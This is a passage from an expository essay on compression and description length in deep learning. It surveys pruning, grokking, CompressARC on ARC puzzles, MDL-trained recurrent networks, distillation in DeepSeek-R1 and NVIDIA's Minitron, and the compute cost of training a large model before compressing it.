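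Despite the improvement, neither the reordered pattern nor the original ticket did well when training started from entirely untrained weights. Both did better with weights from a later point in training. The method also requires training two full networks first. These experiments therefore support training a large network and then pruning it, but they don't show whether the large network is needed because it contains lucky starting weights or because its early training moves the weights somewhere a sparse network can't reach alone.

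### Looking for convolutions in a fully connected network

Pruning removes weights after training, but a penalty can remove them while the network is learning. In *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, Neyshabur (2020) tested whether training with such a penalty would rediscover a compact design that people had invented.

In a convolutional network, each neuron in the first layer looks at a small patch of the image, and neurons at different positions share the same weights. Neyshabur's version used patches of 9 by 9 pixels in three colours and applied each filter at 256 positions. One filter needs 243 weights. If every position has its own weights, it needs 62,208. If every neuron also receives the whole image, it needs 786,432. A large enough fully connected network can compute everything the other two can, but ordinary training doesn't make it behave like them:

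| Network and training | Accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images |
|---|---|
| Convolutional: small patches, shared weights | 87.1% |
| Locally connected: small patches, separate weights | 85.9% |
| Fully connected | 78.6% |
| Fully connected, with a penalty on weights | 82.5% |
| Fully connected, with a penalty and a cut-off | 85.2% |

Most of the benefit of convolution thus came from looking at small patches, and only a little from sharing weights.

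Neyshabur derived the method in the last row from a version of the Occam bound. The number of bits needed to describe a network with many zero weights depends mainly on how many weights are not zero. For a given number of nonzero weights, it grows only logarithmically with the size of the original network, because identifying each remaining connection takes slightly more bits in a larger network. Sharing weights shortens the description only if the pattern of sharing is simple. Otherwise the description has to list which value each connection uses.

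The method, called β-LASSO, pushes every weight a small fixed amount towards zero at each training step, and sets any weight below a cut-off to exactly zero. It uses no information about which pixels are neighbours, so it would do equally well if the pixels of all the images were scrambled in the same way. Yet the first-layer neurons it produced were connected to small patches of the image. They connected to only some of the pixels in each patch, presumably because adjacent pixels contain nearly the same information. The first layer had fewer non-zero weights than the locally connected design.

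A preference for short descriptions therefore led a large network to a structure that generalises better. But the network did not learn weight sharing, which accounts for most of the compactness of a convolution, and Neyshabur left that for future work. The experiment also started with 256 million weights and saved no memory or computation during training. The bound that inspired the method provides no guarantee at this scale.

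Neyshabur compared four network designs on three image collections. On each, the fewer weights a design needed to fit the training images, the better it generalised when all four designs had about a billion weights. The smallest size at which each design fits the data may therefore help predict which will generalise best when all are far larger than necessary.

### Grokking

In some experiments, a network replaces a long solution with a more compact one during a single training run, without anyone removing weights. Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI reported this in 2022 and called it grokking. Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out the mechanism in 2023, in a small transformer (the type of network that language models use) trained on addition modulo 113. This is addition on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 gives 37.

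The network trained on about 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers. It soon got all the training pairs right but did no better than chance on the others. Recording the answers to the 3,831 training pairs one by one takes about 26,000 bits, whereas the rule fits in a line of code. The 2026 essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* recounts that, long after the network had fitted the training data, continued training raised accuracy on the unseen pairs from chance to nearly perfect within a few thousand steps.

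The network had learned to add by means of angles. It works in three stages:

1. It represents each number a as a position on a circle, at the angle wa, where w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k. It does this for a few different values of k.
2. It combines the two positions using the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and a similar one for the sine. The result is the position of the sum.
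3. For every possible answer c, it computes a score from cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.

The network needs several values of k because a single one poorly separates the right answer from some wrong ones. An answer that is wrong by one scores 0.998 with k = 1, almost as much as the right answer, but −0.61 with k = 40. When the scores are added together, the right answer clearly has the highest total.

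Researchers could check this account by reading the circles and trigonometric terms off the weights, and by removing parts of the network and observing the effect. They found that the algorithm forms gradually while accuracy on unseen pairs is still low. That accuracy jumps slightly later, when training removes the memorised answers.

Both solutions fit the training data, so something else must favour the algorithm. In 2023, Vikrant Varma and colleagues at DeepMind proposed an explanation based on circuit efficiency. A circuit here is a part of the network that performs a particular computation, and it is efficient if it gives confident correct answers with small weights. Training included weight decay, which constantly shrinks all the weights. The network memorises first because memorising is quick to learn. But staying confident by memorising requires more weight for each additional pair,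 while the trigonometric circuit needs about the same weight however many pairs there are. Weight decay therefore slowly replaces memorisation with the trigonometric circuit.

This explanation predicts a critical amount of data below which memorising requires smaller weights than generalising. A network that already generalises should then lose this ability if it continues training on a much smaller set of pairs. Varma and colleagues tried this and observed the predicted decline. The result resembles the trade-off in MDL, where stating a rule shortens the total description only once there are enough data, although weight decay penalises the size of the weights and not the number of bits.

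Other studies measure complexity during training more directly. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024), the complexity of suitably regularised networks rises while they memorise and falls sharply when they begin to generalise. *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (2026) applies a new estimate of algorithmic complexity to image networks and finds a similar connection. Models trained on more data had lower complexity and higher accuracy on new images, and complexity rose when a network started to overfit. These measurements show that compression and generalisation occur together. The case for a causal link is stronger in modular addition, because Varma and colleagues used their explanation to predict what would happen when they changed the amount of data.

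Grokking amounts to a large-first search in which the shortening happens during training. But the network keeps all its weights, and only their organisation becomes simpler. The task has an exact rule, and the experimenters chose a small training set and strong weight decay. The essay's author thinks the role of weight decay is fairly well understood in this case, but has doubts about how far the explanation extends to others.

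### Deep learning as a search for programs

*Deep learning as program synthesis* generalises from such cases to the hypothesis that deep learning succeeds because it searches, with a manageable amount of computation, for simple programs that explain the data. A program here is a computation built from small steps, each of which uses only a few inputs. On this hypothesis, Solomonoff's method is the ideal form of the search, and gradient descent is a practical way to reach similar results.

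Besides grokking, the essay relies on work by Chris Olah and colleagues (2020), who traced connections inside InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. A neuron that responds to dogs' heads gets its input from neurons that respond to eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. The same edge detectors contribute to recognising wheels, faces and buildings, which is the kind of reuse Baum expected in compact programs.

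The essay also argues from what networks can represent. The number of neurons needed to approximate an arbitrary smooth function grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so a function of a million pixels would take an impossibly large network. But a network of moderate size can compute anything that a logical circuit of moderate size can. Networks that succeed on photographs must therefore be exploiting some structure in the task, and the author thinks it is the structure of a program. Results on depth support this view, because the functions that deep networks represent far more compactly than shallow ones tend to be computable in successive steps.

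The author acknowledges that fully worked-out examples are rare and could be exceptions. Two theoretical gaps also remain. Programs are discrete but weights vary continuously, so one program can change gradually into another with no obvious point where the first ends and the second begins. And nobody has explained how a method that takes small local steps could find short programs when exhaustive search takes exponential time.

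The essay's tentative answer involves degeneracy, which means that the weights can change in certain directions without changing what the network does. For instance, if a neuron never fires, its output weights can have any value, and the network behaves like a smaller one. Simple programs leave more weights free, so more settings of the weights implement them. Training may also have trouble leaving these regions of weight space, because the error hardly changes there. The author also suggests that simpler programs may lie on the way to more complex ones, which would let gradient descent build a program piece by piece.

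In the discussion below the essay, one reader objects that all networks of the same design are programs of the same length, so training can at most prefer simple functions. The author replies that training depends on the weights as well as the function they compute. Two settings of the weights may compute the same function but have different neighbours, and gradient descent will lead from them to different places.

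### Short rules that gradient descent misses

The more serious objection is that gradient descent can't find some very short rules. Suppose there are 100 yes-or-no inputs, and the answer is "yes" when an odd number of a certain ten are true. Naming the ten inputs takes only 44 bits. But knowing nine of them doesn't help predict the answer, so training gives almost no sign that the network is approaching the solution. A reader of the essay points out that training time for such rules grows roughly as n^k for k relevant inputs out of n, which here is about 10²⁰. Trying all 1.7 × 10¹³ choices of ten inputs would also take a long time. If the examples contain no errors, however, ordinary linear algebra can find the ten inputs from slightly more than 100 examples.

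Pseudorandom functions are an even harder case. They are short programs whose outputs no efficient method can distinguish from chance, if standard cryptography is secure. A person could write such a program into the weights of a large network by hand, but no efficient training method could learn it from examples. The essay's author raises this case in the discussion and agrees that gradient descent differs substantially from Solomonoff's method, which would find the program quickly if computation were free.

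This matters for a popular argument that presents deep learning as a low-compute form of Solomonoff induction. It starts from the bias towards simple functions that Mingard and colleagues measured in networks with random weights. Critics answer that gradient descent doesn't draw weights at random and can reach a solution only through small improvements from its starting point. A network may therefore settle on a longer solution made of separately useful parts, even if a shorter one exists that works only when it is complete. Someone who understands the task can sometimes help by rewarding intermediate results. One reader of the essay recalls an experiment with a rule that combined several simple image judgements. Training on the final answer alone failed at about four judgements, while training on each judgement separately worked with up to 20.

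Another critic argues that if a general preference for simple programs were enough, it would matter little how engineers design the network and prepare its training data, but both make a large difference. Neyshabur's results support this objection. The fully connected network could have represented a convolution, which would have been shorter and more accurate, but after 4,000 passes through the data with ordinary gradient descent, it was still more than eight percentage points less accurate. An explicit penalty closed most of that gap, but people still had to supply the weight sharing.

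## Experiments that minimise description length directly

The penalty in Neyshabur's experiment pushed weights towards zero, which reduces the number of bits in a network only indirectly. Other experiments estimate the number of bits and minimise that estimate directly. They can therefore test separately whether the solution with the shortest description is good and whether a practical search can find it.

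### Solving a puzzle by compressing it

ARC-AGI-1 is a collection of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to apply the rule to one more grid and gets two guesses.

Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, treat solving an ARC puzzle as a compression problem. They consider the shortest program that prints the entire puzzle, including the missing grid, which it may fill with anything. If the program already contains the hidden rule, using that rule to fill the grid takes hardly any extra bits, while an arbitrary grid would have to be written out. The shortest program is therefore likely to print the right answer.

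Trying all programs in order of length would take far too long. Liao and Gu's system, CompressARC, considers only programs that follow one template. The template has blanks for the weights of a neural network and for two random seeds. A completed program works as follows:

1. It uses the first seed to draw a set of random numbers, called z.
2. The network turns z into a probability for each colour in each cell of every grid, including the missing one.
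3. The program uses the second seed to draw the actual colours. This seed must make all the known grids come out exactly right, but the missing grid can come out in any way.

The template has a fixed length, so a shorter program needs shorter seeds. If the network gives the known grids a probability of one in a million, a search would have to try about a million seeds to find one that produces those grids, and a number of that size takes 20 bits to write. In general, the second seed takes about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability of the known grids. The first seed gets longer as the z the network needs becomes less typical of the generator's output.

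Finding the seeds would take time that grows exponentially with their length, so CompressARC estimates their average length instead. It draws z from a distribution that it adjusts during training. The estimate changes smoothly with the weights and this distribution, so gradient descent can reduce it. CompressARC then submits the two answers that came up most often during training, giving less weight to early and uncertain ones.

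CompressARC's network has 76,000 weights, which start from random values on every puzzle. With 2,000 training steps per puzzle, which took about 20 minutes on one consumer graphics card, it solved 20% of the 400 evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the 400 easier training puzzles. Liao and Gu also trained a U-Net, a standard image network, only on the example pairs of each puzzle, and it solved 0.75% of the evaluation puzzles.

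In one puzzle, the solver has to colour boxes by position, for example red for the top and blue for the bottom. Of the 18 parts of z, 14 lost all their information during training. The other four contained the positions of the lines between the boxes and a table matching colours to directions, which is very nearly the rule a person would state.

### What the loss leaves out

CompressARC minimises a quantity that covers the two seeds but not the weights, although the template program has to include separate weights for every puzzle. Liao and Gu call this omission "somewhat reckless" in an appendix and suggest that penalising the weights might improve the results.

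Listing eight grids of 20 by 20 cells in ten colours takes about 10,600 bits, while the omitted weights take 2.4 million bits at 32 bits each. Even at one bit each, the weights would make the program about seven times as long as the list. Because they are not counted, the network could in principle store the puzzle in them without increasing the measured length. Something like this seems to have happened in another puzzle, where one part of z lost most of its information halfway through training but the answer did not change. Liao and Gu believe that the network had memorised that information. They also penalise errors in the known grids more heavily than a true count of bits would.

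The comparison with the U-Net doesn't isolate the effect of compression either, because the two systems also differ in design. Liao and Gu built their network so that swapping colours, rotating the grids or reordering the examples changes its output in the same way. Any preference for a particular colour or direction must then be encoded in z, which adds bits to the description. The U-Net didn't have these symmetries built in, and it automatically scored zero on puzzles whose input and output grids differ in size.

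CompressARC is usually presented as a search for short programs, but it also resembles building a large program and compressing it. The network has many more weights than a typical puzzle has cells, and each part of z starts with room for about 14,000 bits. In the puzzle with the boxes, the network reproduced the known grids almost at once and spent most of its training shortening the description. The pressure to shorten could also remove all the information from a part of z too early. That part never recovered, and in some runs this kept the network from reaching the right answer.

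Other methods score higher. Liao and Gu cite 40% for a brute-force search through rules, although on a different, private set of puzzles, and 87.5% for OpenAI's o3 in 2024, at more than $200 per puzzle. OpenAI trained o3 on enormous amounts of text, while CompressARC used only the puzzle it was solving. CompressARC's score shows that compressing a few examples can be enough to find a rule, but not that this is the best way to solve such puzzles.

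### Using a small network many times

A network can also be compact because it reuses its weights. The Tiny Recursive Model, introduced in *Less is More* (2025), repeatedly applies the same small network to its current answer and a set of intermediate results, improving both a little each time. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), it has 7 million parameters and scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

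Like a loop in a program, the repetition saves length but adds running time. But the training doesn't take into account the network's size in bits, which is 224 million at 32 bits per weight. The model also learns from a whole collection of puzzles. Its success is evidence for reusing a small network, which is part of Baum's argument, but it is little evidence for or against minimising description length.

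### Recurrent networks measured in bits

In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021), Lan, Geyer and colleagues counted every part of the network towards the description length. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps some memory of what it has read. Lan and colleagues tested such networks on formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. One, aⁿbⁿ, consists of any number of a's followed by the same number of b's.

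The code lists the network's units, connections and weights. It writes each weight as a fraction, so simple fractions take fewer bits. The weight 2/5 takes 12 bits: one for the sign, four for the 2 and seven for the 5. The weight 1/10 also takes 12 bits, while 0.02234, which is 1117/50,000, takes 57, even though an ordinary penalty on large weights would favour it because it is smaller.

The search minimises the usual two-part total, which jumps as the fractions change. This rules out gradient descent, so Lan and colleagues used a genetic algorithm with a population of 125,000 random networks, none of which had any hidden units at first. Mutations could add or remove units and connections or change the weights. Over 25,000 generations, a run tested about three billion mutated networks.

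For comparison, they trained standard recurrent networks in 84 configurations, with and without penalties on the weights. The table shows the best network of each kind, chosen by its performance on the test data:

| Task | Training examples | MDL network | Best standard network |
|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 100 | 100% | 99.8% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿdⁿ | 100 | 68.6% | 99.8% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿdⁿ | 500 | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Addition | 100 | 100% | 74.9% |
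| Nested brackets of two kinds | 20,000 | 99.3% | 89.0% |

For brackets, the figure is the share of steps at which every forbidden symbol got a probability below 0.5%. For the other tasks, it is the share of correct predictions among steps where only one symbol could follow.

The standard networks reached 99.8% on aⁿbⁿ but encoded the test data considerably less efficiently than the MDL network. With 100 training strings, the best of them needed 0.53 bits per symbol, compared with 0.29 for the MDL network and a theoretical minimum of 0.26. Some of the MDL networks were also simple enough for Lan and colleagues to prove that they handle strings of every length correctly. *Benchmarking Neural Network Generalization for Grammar Induction* (2023) notes that one or two hidden units were enough for some of these languages.

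The result on aⁿbⁿcⁿdⁿ with 100 strings may be poor because the search failed to find a better network, or because the extra counting would have added more bits to the network than it saved in encoding so few strings. Hwang and colleagues' system likewise introduced recursion only when the examples were long enough to justify it.

### Starting from the right answer

Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) tested the objective separately from the search in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* by starting from networks that already solved the task. With a good objective, the search should keep such a network or replace it with one at least as good. They compared MDL with two standard penalties: L1, which penalises the absolute size of the weights, and L2, which penalises their squares. In their first experiment, a genetic algorithm could change both the design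 and the weights.

The table shows the results for strings such as ((1+1)+1) and for a tiny fragment of English with sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep". Abudy and colleagues measured the loss on all valid strings up to a certain length and compared it with the best possible value:

| Objective | Sums: bits in network | Sums: excess loss | English: bits in network | English: excess loss |
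|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting network | 967 | 0.1% | 870 | 0.0% |
| MDL | 431 | −0.4% | 414 | 2.0% |
| L1 penalty | 1,268 | 1.0% | 1,215 | 12.6% |
| L2 penalty | 1,200 | 1.4% | 1,330 | 21.0% |
| No penalty, with a size limit | 3,004 | 7.0% | 2,625 | 39.4% |

MDL more than halved the size of both hand-built networks, while the other objectives made them larger and usually less accurate. The networks trained without a penalty fitted the training strings best but did worst on the test strings. A test loss can fall slightly below the best possible value because the test set is finite.

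However, MDL did not fully preserve the English grammar. It reduced the two-part total from about 3,103 bits to 2,646, but the resulting network predicted the test strings slightly worse and assigned zero probability to at least one symbol that the grammar allows. With a limited number of examples, a slightly wrong rule can have the shortest total description.

Abudy and colleagues also started gradient descent from correct networks on the three tasks where this was possible. All the networks moved away from the correct solution. On the task with one kind of bracket, the excess loss rose from 0.8% to 1.0% without a penalty, 4.4% with L2 and 5.0% with L1. They tried only one strength for each penalty in this experiment, so weaker penalties might have raised the loss less.

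Both sets of experiments support MDL as an objective on small tasks with exact rules, but finding the solution is a separate problem. Abudy and colleagues think the earlier failure to learn two kinds of brackets perfectly was due to limits of the search, so they started from correct networks.

### A short transformer that training doesn't find

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, developed a measure of description length for transformers that gradient descent can minimise. In this measure, each weight has a range of possible values instead of an exact one. A weight takes few bits to describe if its exact value hardly matters, or if it lies close to one of a few values that many weights share.

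For large enough transformers, the minimum of this measure is provably at most a constant above the shortest two-part description by any computable method. The proof builds a transformer whose weights act as an interpreter. The program it interprets is stored in extra tokens before the input, so a 500-bit program adds 500 bits to the description, on top of a fixed amount for the interpreter. Every layer reuses the same interpreter weights, so the description doesn't grow with the number of layers.

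The theorem applies to the minimum, and training may not reach it. Shaw and colleagues tested this on parity, the task of deciding whether a sequence of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s. They obtained a short solution by writing a symbolic program and compiling it into transformer weights. They then compared it with transformers trained from random weights:

| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the model | Accuracy on longer sequences |
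|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Fit to the data only | – | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2.8 million | 60.4% |
| Compiled from a program | Description length | 870 | 100% |

All three solutions got every training example right. The compiled solution was more than 3,000 times shorter than the one training found, and it was the only one that worked reliably on longer sequences. The objective therefore ranked the solutions correctly, but gradient descent did not come close to the best one.

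To find out why, Shaw and colleagues trained a much simpler network to copy its input. The weights of the short solution form several tight clusters, so each weight takes few bits to describe. When training started from random weights, the clusters merged into a single broad one, and the description stayed long. Shaw and colleagues suggest looking for training methods that prevent this merging.

This is the clearest case in these experiments of a short solution that deserves trust but is hard to find. It also helps explain CompressARC's success. In CompressARC, gradient descent had to shorten only the seeds, and the weights could take any values without adding to the description length.

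### Asking language models for short programs

A language model trained on a lot of code might guess a short program without searching through all the shorter ones. In *The KoLMogorov Test*, Yoran, Zheng and colleagues (2025) gave models sequences of numbers and asked for the shortest program that prints each one. The sequences came from recorded speech, Wikipedia text, human DNA and randomly generated programs.

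In one example, a sequence of 74 numbers from 0 to 255 starts with a patternless stretch, then counts up in threes, ones and fives, and ends by repeating seven of its earlier numbers. Listing the sequence takes 592 bits. The standard compression program GZIP doesn't shorten it, because the counting contains few exact repeats. Encoding it with a language model's predictions, as in prequential coding, takes 416 bits, not including the model itself. A program that describes the stretches takes 320 bits, 181 of them for the patternless numbers at the start.

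Meta's Llama-3.1-405B wrote programs that failed to reproduce 78% of the natural sequences, and OpenAI's GPT-4o failed on 40%. A program that just printed the sequence would have counted as correct, so many of these failures were not merely failures to compress. Some programs were too simple to produce the sequence, while others repeated it in an overcomplicated way. Both models date from 2024, so these error rates may not hold for current models.

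Yoran and colleagues also trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a million pairs of generated programs and their outputs. On new sequences from the same source, it did better than the much larger models and compressed the data better than earlier methods. It still did poorly on real speech, text and DNA. This fits Achille and Soatto's limit on how much past tasks can speed up a new search. A large model can be a good guide to short programs, but it has to have learned the kind of program being sought.

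### Does compressing examples find the rule?

*Compression Presupposes Its Object*, an online essay, argues against treating compression as the essence of intelligence. It says that compressing something means finding a shorter description of an object that already exists, whereas a short program can generate something new. A few lines of code, for example, can print a million digits of π without being given them. The forum LessWrong rejected the essay under its rule against AI-assisted writing, but the distinction is relevant to program search and can be tested.

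One of the essay's examples is a machine that stores a reply for every possible situation. Compressing its table into a short program saves memory but changes none of the replies, so the machine becomes no more intelligent. This is correct and agrees with the theorems on generalisation, which depend on a program's behaviour and not on its stored form. But a search from examples starts with an incomplete table. CompressARC has to fill in a grid it was not given, and Lan and colleagues' networks assign probabilities to strings far longer than any in their training data. In these cases, the short description of the examples is also a program that generates new ones.

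A short description can still capture the wrong rule. Suppose a symmetrical shape moves from the left half of a picture to the right half. "Move it right" and "reflect the picture" both describe the change, but they would give different results for an asymmetrical shape.

*Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (Baek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a rough version of minimum description length that counts operations instead of bits. Its system, the Neural Theorizer, sees pairs of pictures and tries to turn the first into the second by a series of operations it has learned. To decide how many operations to use, it takes the error left after each one, multiplies it by a fixed factor greater than 1 for every operation so far, and chooses the number of operations that gives the smallest result. If the factor is 1.5, for example, an extra operation is worthwhile only if it removes more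 than a third of the remaining error.

Baek and colleagues test the system by taking a program it inferred from one pair of pictures and running it on the first picture of another pair with the same hidden rule. A program that only describes the first pair will usually fail. They report that the inferred programs transfer, and that the system also handles programs longer than any in its training.

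The essay's stronger point is that someone has to choose the language used for compression. The theorems describe how well one can do with a given language or set of models, but they don't supply it. CompressARC illustrates the problem. Liao and Gu designed its layers by hand for ARC puzzles, and they attribute each of its abilities, such as cropping a picture or joining dots with lines, to particular layers. It cannot count, rotate shapes or repeat an operation many times, and shortening the seeds did not make up for these missing operations.

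## Large language models in use and their smaller successors

Researchers retrained the small networks in earlier experiments hundreds of times, which nobody can do with a commercial language model. But many developers now train a large model and then derive smaller ones from it. This is large-first search with the compression stage included. Comparisons between such models are less controlled than the earlier experiments, because the models often differ in data and training as well as size.

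### Three ways to shrink a model

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. At 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values. The model keeps all its weights and connections but loses precision. *Nemotron-H* (2025), a report from the chip maker NVIDIA, gives the example of a model with 56 billion weights. They would need about 104 gibibytes of memory at 16 bits each, but need 29.5 in a 4-bit format, which just fits on a consumer graphics card with 32.

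The most fine-grained pruning methods remove individual weights. Wanda, one such method, scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of its input. A weight of 0.1 on an input of about 50 scores 5, while a weight of 0.5 on an input of about 2 scores only 1 and is removed first. The removed weights become zeros, but the network keeps its shape, so it runs hardly any faster on ordinary hardware.

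Coarser methods remove whole layers (depth pruning) or make the layers narrower (width pruning). In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) used each method to cut the design of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B roughly in half. Depth pruning kept 16 of its 32 layers. Width pruning kept all 32 but shortened the list of numbers passed between them from 4,096 to 3,072, and reduced each layer's inner part from 14,336 units to 9,216.

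Distillation trains a separate small model, the student, on the output of the large model, the teacher. Ordinary training uses only the token that comes next in a text, while distillation can use the probability p that the teacher gives to every possible next token. Training then reduces the sum of p × log₂(p/q) over these tokens, where q is the student's probability for the same token.

Suppose the teacher gives "dog" 60%, "cat" 30% and "horse" 10%, and the text continues with "dog". A student that gives "dog" 60% but swaps the other two probabilities has the same ordinary training loss as the teacher. The distillation loss adds a penalty of 0.32 bits for the swap. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) describes a compressed model for Polish that was trained with only this kind of loss, which does not depend on which token the text contains. In a simpler form of distillation, the student trains on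 text generated by the teacher. Developers often combine distillation with pruning by using the original model as the teacher for the pruned one.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model with 671 billion weights that works through a problem at length before answering. R1 acquired this ability mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reinforcement learning alone raised an early version's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

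DeepSeek then compared two ways of teaching a model with 32 billion weights to reason, both starting from Alibaba's Qwen2.5. One version went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science problems. The other only imitated 800,000 selected examples generated with R1. The table shows the percentage of problems solved at the first attempt, with R1 and two smaller students for comparison:

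| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, 671 billion weights | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Distilled, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, 32 billion | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distilled, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Distilled, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

Distillation did better than reinforcement learning on every test, and on both mathematics tests even the student with 7 billion weights beat the model with 32 billion weights trained by reinforcement learning. A model of the larger size can therefore perform much better than the one this direct search found. Safran and Shamir's small students also often got stuck, although a perfect solution of their size existed.

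A likely reason is that reinforcement learning depends on occasional success. A weak model rarely solves a hard problem, so it has little to learn from, whereas a teacher can show it complete solutions. In early trials with models of 7 and 16 billion weights, DeepSeek saw no meaningful improvement on AIME, and the models' longer answers became repetitive. A later attempt with a 7-billion-weight Qwen model specialised in mathematics reached 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for that model's standard version.

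However, the result depends on the training recipe. In March 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team reported that QwQ-32B, which it had trained with reinforcement learning from a different starting point, performed about as well as R1. DeepSeek's comparison also leaves out the resources needed to create R1, so it shows only that distillation is a good choice for someone who already has a strong teacher.

### Minitron and its successors

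NVIDIA has published the most detailed series of compressed language models. Its Minitron method ranks the parts of a large model by importance, removes the least important ones, and trains the remaining model to reproduce the original's outputs, which is called distillation. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024) introduced the method and used it to shrink a model from 15 billion weights to 8 billion and 4 billion. Training the 8-billion version took one-fortieth as many tokens as training NVIDIA's previous model of that size.

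NVIDIA applied the same approach to newer models, described in *Nemotron-H*, *Minitron-SSM* (2025) and *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025):

| Weights before | Weights after | Training tokens | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 billion | 47 billion | About 300 times fewer than from scratch | Accuracy on par, 1.2 times as fast |
| 12 billion | 9 billion | 20 trillion for the original | Comparable on most tests |
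| 8 billion | 4 billion | 15 trillion for the original, 0.38 trillion for the small one | Compared with other models of similar size |

The first two cuts removed only 16% and 25% of the weights. Larger cuts can do much more damage. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) examined a version of Llama-3.1-8B after NVIDIA had removed half its layers. After distillation on about 94 billion tokens and some further training, the model solved 23.9% of a set of school mathematics problems (49% of the original model's score) and 15.3% of a set of short programming tasks (34% of the original's score). Its later training also differed from the original's, so pruning may not explain the whole loss. In NVIDIA's tests, reported in *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024), width pruning preserved more accuracy than removing layers.

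The French company Mistral also used this approach to make a family of models, as *Ministral 3* (2026) describes. It pruned Mistral Small 3.1 to 14 billion weights and trained the result, then pruned that model to 8 billion and then to 3 billion. Mistral Small 3.1 was the teacher at every stage.

### Counting the teacher's cost

The savings in training tokens leave out the tokens spent on the large model. A rough rule is that training takes 6 arithmetic operations per weight and token, and running a finished model takes 2. For the 4-billion-weight model in the last row of the table, this gives:

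| Step | Operations |
|---|---|
| Train the 8-billion model on 15 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Distil it into the 4-billion model on 0.38 trillion tokens | 0.15 × 10²³ |
| Alternative: train a 4-billion model directly on 15 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10²³ |

If a company needs the 8-billion-parameter model anyway, producing the smaller one adds only about 2% to the cost. For a company that wants only the small model, training the large one and compressing it costs about twice as much as training the small one directly on the same amount of text.

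In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) studied this trade-off with models of 143 million to 12.6 billion weights. They fitted a formula that predicts a student's loss on new text from its size, the number of tokens it trains on and the teacher's own loss. If a good teacher already exists, or will serve many students, distillation gives a better student for a limited budget. Direct training catches up with enough computation or text, and larger students need a larger budget before it does. If the budget must also cover training a teacher for a single student, direct training always gives the better result.

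Improving the teacher can also make the student worse. Busbridge and colleagues found that once a teacher is too far ahead of what the student can learn, further improvements make its predictions harder to imitate. They attribute this to a gap between the two models' ability to learn, and a difference in size is only one cause of that gap.

These findings limit what one can conclude from Safran and Shamir's experiments with networks of the minimal size. Ordinary language models are probably far above the minimal size for the loss they reach, and they get feedback on their predictions from every token of text. Under those conditions, training a large model first offers no general advantage once the compute used to train it is counted. DeepSeek's problems gave much less feedback, which may be why direct training did so badly on them. Busbridge and colleagues' formula applies to text prediction,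 so it doesn't settle how distillation compares with reinforcement learning on hard problems.

Xu and colleagues made a similar comparison for pruning. They trained a model with Llama's 8-billion-weight design on 200 billion tokens, removed about half its weights, and trained the rest on another 50 billion. They compared the result with networks of the same pruned design that started from random weights. The table gives average accuracy on eight tests for six of the variants:

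| Pruning method | From scratch, 50 billion tokens | Pruned, 200 + 50 billion | From scratch, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth (Minitron) | 60.7% | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| Width (Minitron) | 59.9% | 66.3% | 67.5% |
| Width (FLAP) | 57.7% | 66.5% | 65.1% |
| Depth and width (Sheared LLaMA) | 58.4% | 65.9% | 65.3% |
| Single weights (Wanda) | 61.6% | 68.1% | 67.2% |
| Single weights (SparseGPT) | 61.9% | 67.5% | 66.3% |

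With 50 billion tokens each, the pruned networks always beat those that started untrained. The advantage shrank with heavier pruning and nearly vanished when only about a fifth of the weights remained. When the untrained networks received all 250 billion tokens, they overtook both Minitron variants but stayed slightly behind the other pruned networks. Xu and colleagues conclude that pruning single weights passes on something that more text can't replace, while coarse pruning mostly saves time. But two of the coarse methods also kept a small lead, which doesn't quite fit that conclusion.

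The last comparison also gives pruning the advantage of more computation. A larger model needs more computation per token, so for the four coarse methods, the pruning route used about 1.6 times as much as training from scratch on 250 billion tokens.

### The falling price of a fixed capability

Outside these experiments, a capability usually appears first in an expensive model and later in a cheaper one. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) measured this with prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Among the best-value models, the cost of reaching a given score on science and mathematics tests fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The average fall was similar on a software test, but there was too little data to be sure that the cost fell at all. Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on such tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

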